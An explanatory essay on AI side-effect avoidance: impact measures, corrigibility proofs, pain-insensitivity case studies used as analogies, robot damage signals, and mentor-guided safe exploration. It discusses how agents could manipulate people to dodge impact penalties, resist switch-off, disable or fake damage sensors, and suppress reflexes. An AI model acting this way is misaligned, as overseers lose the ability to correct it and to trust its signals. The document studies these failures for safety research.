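An agent can satisfy an impact measure and still cause the harm its designer wanted to avoid. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty, λ, for each tonne of waste. Suppose one reaction earns 10 points and releases 2 tonnes of poison, while another earns the same and releases 5 tonnes of oxygen. Their scores are 10 − 2λ and 10 − 5λ. If λ is between 0 and 5, the controller chooses the reaction that releases poison. If λ is above 5, both scores are negative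 and it shuts the plant down.

The remedy is to give different effects different values. AUP allows this through its choice of auxiliary rewards, but the designer may again leave out some effects.

Penalizing an agent for everything people do in response to it gives it a reason to interfere with them. But excluding their reactions from the penalty creates another loophole, in which the agent gets people to cause side effects on its behalf. A commenter on the forum post *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* agreed that this creates an incentive to manipulate people and called it potentially very bad.

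Lindner and colleagues also criticise the proposal to use the inaction baseline and prevent unwanted offsetting by rewarding every state in which the task is complete. A reward large enough to stop the agent from putting a rescued vase back on the belt could make it accept new damage to stay in those states. The reward would also give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. And many tasks, such as running a factory, are never complete.

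### The first contact with the real world

Schimpf and Fluri argue that a method for avoiding side effects should provide guarantees before the agent first acts in the real world, work when the agent has incomplete information, and allow drastic action when necessary. They examined relative reachability, AUP and the future-task method and concluded that none met all of these requirements. They based this conclusion on argument and ran no experiments.

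The demand for guarantees at first contact concerns harms that an agent has never experienced. All three methods need a period of learning before their penalties are meaningful, and in the SafeLife experiments the first 1.1 million of 5 million steps carried no side-effect penalty. An agent that spends this period in the real world can do real damage, while one that spends it in a simulation may later meet dangers that the simulation lacked. Schimpf and Fluri do credit AUP with some promising theoretical results on setting the permitted level of impact safely.

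The future-task method does not remove the need for this learning period, but it can do without a table of every pair of states. One network estimates how far the agent is from each possible future goal. If the agent needs n steps to reach a goal, and would have needed n′ steps had it done nothing since the start, then in a world without chance events the goal adds an amount proportional to

γ^max(n, n′)

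Suppose γ is 0.9 and inaction would have left the agent 3 steps from a goal. The goal contributes 0.73 if the agent is still 3 steps away, 0.59 if it is 5 steps away, and nothing if a broken vase makes the goal impossible. A goal that would have become impossible anyway, such as serving sushi that a customer has eaten, contributes nothing whatever the agent does, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, where it caused fewer side effects than a penalty for irreversible actions.

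Schimpf and Fluri found a weakness in this comparison. Suppose a second, hostile AI would ruin most of the world if the agent did nothing. Almost every future goal would then be impossible in the inaction baseline and would contribute nothing, even if the agent had prevented the disaster. From then on, the agent would lose almost nothing by causing damage itself.

A commenter suggested that an agent should stop and ask a person before taking a necessary but drastic action. The reply was that almost every decision closes off some option, so the agent could pass nearly all its decisions to people, who might not understand its plans.

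*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proposed penalties based on a measure of distance between states, and proved that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact. The method works with learning algorithms that have no model of the world, and has error bounds for optimal policies. Those bounds do not cover the mistakes of an agent that is still learning, and the experiments again used gridworlds.

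### Attainable utility inside a proof

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) makes AUP one part of a larger design. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it and switch it off. The paper gives such an agent five goals, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact, and do the task. Each goal has its own score and weight.

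The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for violating the other goals. Suppose task scores lie between −1 and 1 and the smallest impact that matters has a score of −0.05. The weight on low impact must then be more than 2/0.05 = 40 times the weight on the task. This rule replaces the search for λ, but somebody still has to decide which impacts matter.

Nayebi also adapts AUP to agents that cannot see the whole state. The penalty compares the agent's expected value for each auxiliary score before and after an action. If the agent is 90% sure that the off-switch works and would be only 60% sure after the action, the expected score changes by 0.3.

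The main theorem limits the probability that the agent will act without approval, switch itself off, lie or have a penalised impact at any time during T rounds:

P(failure) ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1))

Here ε combines the errors in the learned scores and in planning, and C is smaller when the safety margins between the weighted goals are larger. The sum grows with T because failures in later rounds reduce a discounted total only slightly, so even a nearly optimal agent might fail in those rounds.

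The theorem's conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest total score possible in one round. The margin for low impact cannot exceed that goal's weight, α₄, and M is more than four times α₄ because the three higher-priority goals have larger weights. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, which means the agent almost ignores the future. With a γ of 0.1, the sum in the bound reaches 1.1 billion after ten rounds. To keep the bound on failure below 1%, ε would have to be less than about a hundred-billionth of α₄.

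Nayebi suggests that current language models could estimate impact from distances between their internal representations, but notes that extending this from short chats to agents that work for hours will require richer data. He describes the remaining challenge as one of data coverage and generalisation. The theorem requires the learned scores to be accurate for every possible history, including those in which the agent causes a kind of damage that never occurred in training. If the impact score is badly wrong for such a history, the agent can cause the damage without penalty, and the bound does not apply.

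## People who feel no pain and robots given a damage signal

Nayebi's agent has to learn from data how much damage an action does, but a sensor in an agent's own body can respond to the first injury without training. Pain serves this purpose in people and animals. People born without the ability to feel pain are the nearest human equivalent of an agent whose reward omits damage to itself. Other people lose the ability through disease. Engineers have tried to supply an artificial damage signal, first to patients and later to robots.

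### Injuries at each age

Congenital insensitivity to pain is a group of very rare genetic conditions. People with these conditions may feel touch and tell hot from cold, but they feel no pain from a burn or a broken bone. Most of the evidence comes from reports on single patients or families.

Children who feel no pain often injure themselves first by biting. *Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhydrosis* describes a five-year-old girl and her two-year-old brother, who began chewing their fingers when their teeth came in and bit off the tips of their tongues. Their physician suggested removing all their teeth, but the parents refused. Burns and fractures follow once children can move around. A Turkish boy in *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* was 15 months old when hot liquid burned his face, neck and body, apparently without pain. His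 comprehension was normal at 18 months, but he hit his head and bit himself, and his skull fractured several times. Another boy, in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain without Anhidrosis*, hurt his little toe while playing at the age of three. He did not complain, the toe became infected, and he lost it.

The injuries continue into adulthood. A *Case Report* describes a Chinese man of 42 who bit his fingers at the age of one and, at ten, repeatedly broke bones and burned himself without noticing. In his thirties, many small injuries and painless fractures deformed his joints. *Total hip arthroplasty in a patient with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Erdil, Bilsel and colleagues, 2012) describes a woman of 37 who had broken her legs several times and needed a new hip.

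The man also smoked and often burned his fingers on lit cigarettes, although he could tell hot from cold. This resembles the reward gap. He was harmed many times and survived, but no burn brought an immediate penalty. The serious consequences, such as an infection or a stiff joint, came much later and were hard to trace to a single action.

People who feel no pain have to rely on instruction and inspection instead. Pérez-López, Cabrera-González and colleagues (2015), in *Update Review and Clinical Presentation in Congenital Insensitivity to Pain and Anhidrosis*, conclude that prevention is still the only possible treatment for the form in which patients also cannot sweat. Young children depend on other people for this. *From the Destruction of Two Lumbar Segments to Thoracic‐Lumbar‐Pelvic Fusion* describes a girl who broke bones at about the age of three. She felt no pain and could not yet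 explain much, so her family paid too little attention and did not keep the fractures strictly immobilised. The fractures healed slowly, and she developed a limp and broke more bones.

None of these reports measures how well patients protect themselves after training. They probably exaggerate the danger, because someone who has learned to check the bath water and inspect their feet is less likely to appear in one. The two adults reached 42 and 37, so people can survive for decades without ever having felt pain. But the man's older brother, who had similar symptoms, had died in a severe accident the year before.

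The comparison with machines is limited because these patients lack both a penalty for damage and the reflex that pulls a hand away from a flame. The form without sweating also involves intellectual disability, so slower learning may explain some of the injuries. *Neglected painless wounds in a child with congenital insensitivity to pain* (Akhaddar and Malih, 2014) offers better evidence. It describes a 13-year-old boy whose mental development was normal but who had still lost part of a finger and a toe. However, his sense of touch was weak, while a robot may have excellent sensors with no penalty attached to them. The cases show that a capable learner can fail to protect its body when damage does not hurt, but not that every such learner will.

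*Congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis* attributes many of the wounds to curiosity. A reinforcement learning agent that explores will likewise keep trying harmful actions if they don't lower its reward.

### A warning that patients could switch off

Leprosy allows a different comparison, because patients usually felt pain normally before the disease damaged their nerves. Paul Brand, a hand surgeon, treated leprosy patients in India. According to the International Leprosy Association, he argued that they lost fingers and toes because tissue they had injured without the warning of pain became infected, not because the disease itself caused decay. These patients remembered pain and knew what fire does to skin, but their earlier experience did not protect them once they could no longer feel pain.

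In WORLD's *Thanking God for the blessing of pain*, the writer Philip Yancey recalls Brand saying that if he could give his patients only one gift, it would be pain. Brand tried to build a substitute for it, as he recounts in *Pain: The Gift Nobody Wants*, a memoir in which he praises pain for protecting the body from constant and repetitive stress (Hektoen International, 2017). Patients wore pressure sensors on their hands, and a sound warned them when the pressure became dangerous, but they ignored it when they wanted to finish a job. Brand's team then replaced the sound with an electric shock to a part of the body that could still feel. Patients switched the device off before doing something that would set off the shock, then switched it back on afterward. Brand eventually abandoned the project. His account is a recollection and gives no figures for how often patients ignored or avoided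 the warnings.

Pfeiffer, Rhode and Fabric (1969), in *An experimental device to provide substitute tactile sensation from the anaesthetic hand*, put flexible pressure sensors on the fingers and used a tone whose pitch varied with the pressure. A patient could hear the pressure rising before it became dangerous, but still had to choose to let go.

An agent that maximises reward has the same choice if it can reach the switch. Suppose a job earns 10 points, the shock subtracts 15 and switching off the device subtracts 1. The agent scores −5 for doing the job with the device on, 0 for leaving the job alone and 9 for switching the device off and doing the job. A stronger shock does not help, because the agent never receives it. The damage to the hand is the same whether the device is on or off.

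### How a reflex makes learning possible

Seymour (2019), in *Pain: a precision signal for reinforcement learning and control*, separates nociception, nerves' detection of harmful stimuli, from pain, the internal signal the brain learns from. He gives the example of a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling the hand away limits that burn, but most of the benefit comes from all the later times the child does not touch a stove.

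Suppose touching a stove does 20 units of harm if the child is slow to let go and 2 units if a reflex pulls the hand away. A child who never learned to avoid it would touch it 30 times.

| | No learning | Learns from the first burn |
|---|---|---|
| No reflex | 30 × 20 = 600 | 20 |
| Reflex | 30 × 2 = 60 | 2 |

Learning prevents more harm than the reflex does, but only if the child survives the first burn. If any burn above 15 units were fatal, a child without the reflex would die before it could use the lesson. When a danger hurts before it kills, a reflex and a pain threshold well below the level of serious damage allow the child to survive and learn from it repeatedly.

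A learner often has to be hurt more than once before it knows which action to avoid. Seymour considers a sequence of five actions that ends in pain, where the learner has to find out which action was the mistake. Reinforcement learning solves this *credit assignment problem* by passing the prediction of pain back to earlier steps. In the simplest version, the learner replaces its prediction at each step with its prediction for the next one. The first burn changes only the prediction at the last step, and the second also changes the one before it. The warning reaches the first step only after five burns, so the learner has to survive all five.

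Seymour argues that the brain combines several systems. Innate responses act within a few hundred milliseconds. Pavlovian learning triggers them early, when the brain recognises a cue that has preceded pain. Instrumental learning finds new actions that prevent the pain, and planning with an internal model can also draw on instruction and watching others. In simulations he cites, a learner with all of these systems learned more safely than learners with only one.

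People also generalise predictions of pain to things that look similar or belong to a similar category, so someone who has burned a hand on one stove may avoid a kind of stove they have never touched. They know about a harm they haven't experienced, but that knowledge draws on pain they have already felt. A person born unable to feel pain has to rely instead on what others say and on the visible results of injuries.

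According to Seymour, the brain also appears to store pain and relief separately. If one action brings a reward of 10 and pain of 8, and another brings a reward of 2 and no pain, both total 2, so a learner that stores only totals cannot tell them apart. Storing reward and pain separately lets it choose the painless action, as an agent with a separate safety critic can.

The brain can reduce pain too, for example when escape or a large reward matters more. Innate responses begin so early in the pain pathway that the brain may have to suppress the incoming signal at the spinal cord to stop them. A robot would sometimes need the same ability. A robot lifting a patient out of bed, for example, should not let go just because its hand becomes too hot. But a robot that can suppress its reflex might also learn to do so when it shouldn't, as Brand's patients did.

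A damage signal can also cause too much avoidance. Some people with back or joint pain become so afraid of movement that they stop moving, and Seymour notes that the inactivity can cause further injury.

An animal can have reflexes to harm without learning to avoid it. Experimenters held burning matches to the noses of ten Scottish terriers raised in restricted surroundings. Seven made reflex movements but did not try to escape, and three of the dogs repeatedly poked their noses into the flame. The dogs could sense strong stimuli, since an electric shock greatly disturbed them. They apparently lacked some early experience that normally connects pain with avoidance.

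Evolution produced the pain system. Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes death as a slow outer signal that shapes faster inner ones. The outer signal is accurate but carries very little information, just as bankruptcy gives a company one bit of feedback on billions of decisions. The inner signals arrive quickly and often, but they can be wrong.

Researchers have used this arrangement with artificial agents. Gwern describes a population of 30 agents that learned to play capture the flag in Quake. Each agent learned from its own internal rewards for events during the game. A slower process replaced the weaker agents with altered copies of better ones and changed their internal rewards as well. An agent could in principle inherit a penalty for damage it had never suffered, because earlier agents had suffered it.

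### What a walking robot is charged for

For walking robots, the designer usually decides in advance what should count as harmful. A reward for a four-legged robot might have the form

r = v − c₁ Σ τ² − c₂ n − c₃ f

Here v measures how closely the robot matches its target walking speed, and τ is the torque, or turning force, at each joint. n is the number of body parts other than the feet that hit something, and f is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. The constants set the weight of each term.

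Squaring the torque makes the total penalty smaller when motors share a load. One motor at 40 newton metres adds 1,600 to the sum, while two motors at 20 add 800 between them. The square is also a rough measure of heat, because a motor's current rises with its torque and the heat rises with the square of the current. These terms all penalize things that tend to cause damage. They don't measure damage directly, so the robot learns to avoid those things whether or not anything breaks.

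A fall usually ends the episode, so when penalties exceed the reward, falling immediately can be the best option, as it was for the delivery robot. Some training programs therefore raise any negative total to zero. This removes the incentive to fall, but once the total has reached zero, further strain on the motors does not lower it.

Early in training, the robot falls constantly. If 4,000 simulated copies each fall once every ten seconds, they fall 24,000 times a minute, and a reset undoes any damage. No laboratory could supply that many real robots, so designers have nearly all the falls happen in simulation.

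Robot simulators calculate how rigid parts move and push against each other, but they usually leave out how hot a motor becomes, how fast a gear wears and when a leg cracks. The torque penalty only approximates the effect of heat. A motor that runs at 40 newton metres for one minute gets the same total penalty whether it runs continuously or in sixty one-second bursts with rests between them. A real motor can cool during the rests, so only the continuous run may burn it out. To learn the difference, the robot needs temperature in its state and in its reward.

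Wear is harder to include because it takes longer than an episode. Suppose a gearbox survives a million hard landings or ten million soft ones. At two landings a second, it lasts about 139 hours with hard landings and 1,389 with soft ones. A 20-second episode contains 40 landings, which use up at most 0.004% of the gearbox's life. The reset then restores the gearbox, so the robot would never train with a broken one, even if the simulator modelled wear perfectly.

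An engineer who knew these figures could penalize the robot for each hard landing by a millionth of the price of a gearbox. The robot would then learn to land softly without breaking anything. But the figure of a million would most likely have to come from tests in which other gearboxes broke.

### A robot arm that pulls away from a hot cup

Sensors on the robot can detect harmful contact as it happens. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, designed a reflex system based on a model of human skin. The model is a layer of soft material 2 centimetres thick, filled with artificial nerve cells that send pulses while an object presses on them. In the outer part of the skin, the number of active cells is

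N = ρ π δ (2Rδ − δ²)

where δ is how deep the object presses, R is its radius and ρ is the number of cells per cubic metre. With their density of ten million, a ball with a radius of 10 centimetres activates about 6 cells at a depth of 1 millimetre and about 25 at 2 millimetres. Doubling the depth thus roughly quadruples the signal.

The system also uses the speed and pressure of the contact and how often contacts repeat. It sorts each contact into one of four classes.

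| Class | Contact | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | None or soft | Carries on and compensates for the push |
| Light pain | Light | Moves back smoothly, then returns |
| Moderate pain | Strong | Moves back faster and further, then returns |
| Severe pain | Hard enough to risk damage | Stops the task and holds up only its own weight |

After severe pain, the arm cannot return to its task until a person intervenes. This prevents it from making the damage worse.

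Kuehn and Haddadin first simulated collisions, then tested the reflexes on a real KUKA industrial arm. Nobody had built the artificial skin, so they fed the controller readings from a commercial fingertip sensor, the BioTac, in place of the pulses. The arm had to hold a fixed position while a person pressed the sensor with a finger. It moved back slightly for light pain and further for moderate pain. In another test, they lightly touched the sensor with a plastic cup of water at about 100 °C. The arm turned every joint by 5 degrees and waited 4 seconds before recovering, which was enough to avoid longer contact. They did not report a success rate for these demonstrations.

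The arm did not learn from any of these contacts. Kuehn and Haddadin set the thresholds and responses by hand, and after light or moderate pain the arm went back to the position it had been holding. If someone left the cup there, the arm would touch it again. A counter made the arm stiffer when contacts followed each other quickly, but its value faded once the contacts stopped.

A designer could make the arm avoid the cup by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the sensor registers pain. Training would then lower the value of reaching towards the cup. The arm would still need the reflex to limit each injury as it happens, because the penalty, like the fear model of Lipton and colleagues, comes too late to help in the first accident. The reflex alone would teach the agent no more than the filter of Yang and colleagues did.

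The protection a reflex gives depends on how fast the arm is moving. If the reflex takes 20 milliseconds to start, an arm moving at 0.5 metres per second travels 1 centimetre into the 2-centimetre soft layer before it begins to brake. It must then brake at 12.5 metres per second squared or more to stop within the remaining centimetre. At 1 metre per second, the arm travels the full 2 centimetres before the reflex starts. A designer can therefore guarantee protection only below a certain speed, and only where the sensor covers the point of contact.

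### Skin that reports its own injuries

An electronic skin can cover much more of a robot than a fingertip sensor can. In December 2025, City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* announced one with a built-in pain reflex. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a thesis on the design, gives its pressure resolution as 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object. The sensors send pulses that become more frequent as pressure increases. Other features of the pulses identify the sensor, so signals from many places can share a single channel.

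If pressure exceeds a set pain threshold, the skin triggers a movement without involving the robot's central controller. TechSpot reports that in tests, a robot arm covered with the skin recoiled from excessive pressure. Like the KUKA arm's reflex, this one protects the robot, but the robot doesn't learn from it.

The skin also detects existing damage. Each sensor sends a pulse at regular intervals to confirm that it works. If the pulses stop, the system marks that area as damaged or disconnected. The skin consists of magnetic patches, so a person can replace only the damaged one. Whalen, a science journalist, adds that several contacts at once can still confuse the system.

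Researchers at NTU Singapore made artificial pain receptors from memtransistors, electronic devices that both store and process information, so that a robot could learn which stimuli are damaging. A fixed threshold cannot do this, but the robot must also connect a damaging stimulus with the action that led to it.

The regular pulses could partly solve the problem that Brand could not. If the reward function subtracts 20 points whenever a sensor stops sending pulses, then switching the device off and doing the job is worth 10 − 1 − 20 = −11, so the agent does better by not doing the job. This works until the agent finds a way to imitate the pulses. It also penalizes every broken wire as much as a wound, which is reasonable if the robot could have prevented the break.

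Even a perfect skin would miss damage that involves no contact, such as an overheating motor.

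## Unknown traps and what a mentor can guarantee

A damage sensor responds only to the kinds of damage its designers expected. An agent may also meet a trap that nobody has thought of, where a single mistake cannot be undone. To trust the agent, people need a limit on the probability of that mistake. Testing can establish a limit only for fairly large risks, and no learning method can guarantee one without extra assumptions. Most existing proofs assume the agent has a *mentor*, a trusted person or program that chooses an action when the agent asks.

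### How many trials a small risk requires

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. The chance that it completes 10,000 steps without one is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, the risk per step would have to be about one in a million.

A tester could try to demonstrate such a low rate by running the agent many times and counting failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

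p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Showing a failure rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. At ten minutes per trial, one robot would need 57 years of continuous operation, and a hundred robots about seven months. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. If the failures are real catastrophes, the test is also dangerous, because an agent that fails once in a million trials would cause three on average over three million trials.

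The trials must also come from the conditions in which people will use the agent. Suppose one trip in 100,000 includes a kind of staircase that was missing from the tests, and the robot always falls there. It will fail at least ten times in every million trips, even though it passed three million trials. For the same reason, three million trips through the same ten buildings are weak evidence that the robot is safe in an eleventh. If the agent keeps learning after the tests, its policy may change, and the results may no longer apply.

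### Two worlds that no agent can tell apart

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a small example of why proofs also need extra assumptions. An agent can take action a, which earns 1 point and changes nothing, or action b, which moves it into a trap, a state where it earns nothing forever. In a second environment, the effects are swapped. Before its first action, the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in. If it chooses a with probability p, it enters the trap with probability 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. The risk is therefore at least 50% in at least one of them, however intelligent the agent is.

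*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to high reward forever or low reward forever, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. Researchers avoid the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, already knows something about what is safe, or can get help.

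The way researchers measure success can hide an assumption that mistakes are recoverable. *Regret* is the gap between what an agent achieved and what a reference policy would have achieved. If researchers compare the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent is now, an agent in Hell has no regret, because no policy could do better from there. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for low regret of this kind across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

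### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that even this forgiving standard, *asymptotic optimality*, is dangerous. An agent meets it if, in every environment that a computer program can describe, its expected future reward approaches the best that any policy could still achieve from the agent's current position.

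The proof relies on a "No Heaven" assumption, which is that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 any number of times. The argument runs as follows for an agent that keeps returning to the roof of a tall building.

1. Suppose the agent never jumps.
2. Imagine another environment that is identical to the real one until the agent jumps, and then gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. A computer program can describe this environment, so the agent has to become optimal there too.
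3. Since the agent never jumps, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
4. In the imagined environment, every visit to the roof is a chance to get maximal reward for ever. The agent keeps passing it up for less, so it never becomes optimal there.

An agent that jumps a few times and then stops fails in the same way, because the imagined environment could require one more jump. To be asymptotically optimal, the agent has to keep jumping while it can reach the roof. If the risk of each jump stays above some minimum, a jump will eventually destroy the agent.

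The agent can avoid destruction only by losing the ability to destroy itself, for example because it can no longer reach any roof. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call such an agent incapacitated. The word suits an agent in the real world, which must have lost most of its other abilities if it cannot find any way to destroy itself, but it would be too strong for a chess program. The theorem also applies to other events, so an agent that keeps having opportunities to injure a bystander will eventually do so.

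One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal by not finding out.

### A Bayesian agent that sensibly stops exploring

An agent that weighs the probabilities can decide that an experiment is not worthwhile. In an example from the same paper, one button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. The chance that it pays from the very start is 25%. The discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 has a value of 0.5. If the agent tries the uncertain button once at the start and returns to the other one after a failure, the expected value is

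0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59

This exceeds 0.5, so the agent should experiment. Now suppose it tries the uncertain button at step 100 and gets nothing. The probability that this button will never pay has risen to 102/103, or about 99%. One more attempt is worth at most

102/103 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 × 1 ≈ 0.46

The agent therefore never presses the button again. If the button would have started giving reward at step 1,000, the agent will not find out, so it is not asymptotically optimal. AIXI may also stop exploring, which Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider reasonable given their theorem. But whether such an agent stops before a fatal experiment depends on its prior, as it did with the anvil.

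### Exploring only where the way back is open

An agent can also limit its experiments to those it can undo. In Moldovan and Abbeel's method, for example, the user sets a *safety level*, the minimum probability that the agent can return home. Listing the safe states would not be enough, because a state can be safe to visit once but not a hundred times.

An agent also needs to know which way back to take, not just that one exists. Suppose it considers two maps of a valley equally likely. Each shows one path out and one dead end, but the path out on one map is the dead end on the other. A way out certainly exists, but an agent that enters the valley has only a 50% chance of choosing it. It therefore needs a single plan for returning that is likely to work across all the maps it considers possible. Deciding whether such a plan exists is *NP-hard*, which means no known method solves every case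 efficiently. Moldovan and Abbeel replaced the requirement with a stricter one that a program can check quickly. This preserves the guarantee but may rule out some safe exploration.

They tested the method in a simulation of 2 square kilometres of Mars, using real height data. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could drive into a crater and get stuck. Over 15,000 steps, they measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain.

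| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious rover learned more than twice as much. But caution also limits what an agent can learn, and the rover with a 70% safety level learned the most. At 100%, safe exploration was impossible.

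With a safety level of 98%, the risk over a whole mission can still exceed 2%. The agent makes a new plan after every step and treats its current position as the new home, so the permitted risk can add up. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* offers similar guarantees with less computation, but only for environments without chance events.

Neither method rules out harm to bystanders, because a robot that has injured somebody can still drive home.

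### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves all exploration to a mentor. The mentor does not have to be good at the task, but people must be able to trust it not to cause the catastrophe they are worried about. They would choose a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

Mentee assigns probabilities to possible environments and to policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it estimates how much watching the mentor for a while would change these probabilities. The larger the expected change, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. When the mentor doesn't act, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward.

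In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep deferring at some minimum rate, which would give it an infinite amount of information. Once it has little left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict what the mentor's policy would earn and would detect if its own policy earned less.

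The researchers tested Mentee in a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells gave a reward of 1 on 75% of visits, while others were traps that gave −30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps.

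This test favoured Mentee because its mentor knew every trap. The theorem also does not guarantee that Mentee is safe overall. If Mentee generalises badly when acting by itself, it can still enter a trap that it predicts to be harmless.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this weakness by making the agent pessimistic. The agent considers possible environments, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them. If three environments have probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, an agent with a β of 0.9 considers the first two, while an agent with a β of 0.96 considers all three.

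The agent asks its mentor for help when the mentor might do much better than this worst case. To decide, it draws one environment and one mentor policy at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the policy's value in that environment. If this value exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent asks for help. It also asks for help if every available policy has a worst case of zero.

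The protection comes from an imaginary copy of the real environment that is identical until some event E first happens, after which all rewards are zero for ever. As with AIXI's programs before the anvil fell, no experience before E can change the relative probabilities of the copy and the real environment. Here this helps the agent, because it can never rule out the copy. As long as the copy is among the environments it considers, the worst-case reward after causing E is zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

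Let w be the initial probability of the real environment and c the copy's probability relative to it. The chance that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time is then at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

If w is 1% and c is 0.1%, β must be at least 0.9999999 to keep the risk below 1%. If the agent first watches the mentor until it assigns the real environment a probability of 50%, a β of 0.999995 is enough. The 1% limit on risk applies to the agent's whole lifetime, and nobody has to describe or even recognise E.

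The agent also avoids harmless new things unless its mentor tries them first, like the robot that avoided both lava and gold. Every action is new in some detail, so an agent that refused all novelty could never act on its own. For a given β, the guarantee is therefore useful only for events that the agent's prior makes plausible enough to consider, generally those with fairly simple descriptions.

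A pessimistic agent can do better than its mentor. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose the better action more than half the time in the long run. More generally, the agent does at least as well as its mentor over time and asks for help less and less often. But there is no bound on how long this takes, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of environments.

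### Asking only when an action might be unsafe

Kosoy obtained a bound for a finite period by considering only a finite number of possible environments, each with a finite number of states. The agent can delegate any action to an advisor, who must never enter a trap and must, in every state, have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action.

Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both an environment and how the advisor behaves in it. From time to time, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers possible. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is still among them, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

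This solves the problem of the two environments with swapped actions. The advisor always chooses a in the first and b in the second. The agent is not sure of either action, so it delegates. If the advisor chooses a, the agent can rule out the second environment and choose a by itself from then on.

The agent's regret, measured against the best possible policy and scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is at most proportional to

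N^1.5 × (1 − γ)^(1/4)

where N is the number of hypotheses and γ is the discount factor. This expression leaves out some factors, such as the number of actions. As γ approaches 1, the agent plans further ahead and the bound approaches zero, but very slowly. An agent with a discount factor γ plans about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. With 100 hypotheses, the expression falls to 1% only when the agent plans about 10^20 steps ahead. The theorem proves that safe learning with an advisor is possible, but the bound is too loose to certify a real robot.

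### Why average risk is the wrong measure

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee that the average regret per step approaches zero. This is a reasonable goal when each mistake loses only a little reward, but it permits any number of catastrophes. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 in a million steps. Its error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if each mistake has a 1% chance of being fatal, the agent's chance of survival falls from 37% to 0.004%.

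Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore measure the total risk. At each step t, the agent sees a situation x and takes an action y. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product of the payoffs:

μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T)

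Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period and the agent has 98%, the regret is 1.9 percentage points. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was. It learns only from the actions the mentor demonstrates.

The aim is for this total to approach zero as the period T gets longer. This is possible even though risk can only accumulate from one step to the next, because the agent knows T in advance and can be more careful when it has to survive for longer.

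### A perfect mentor and a doomed agent

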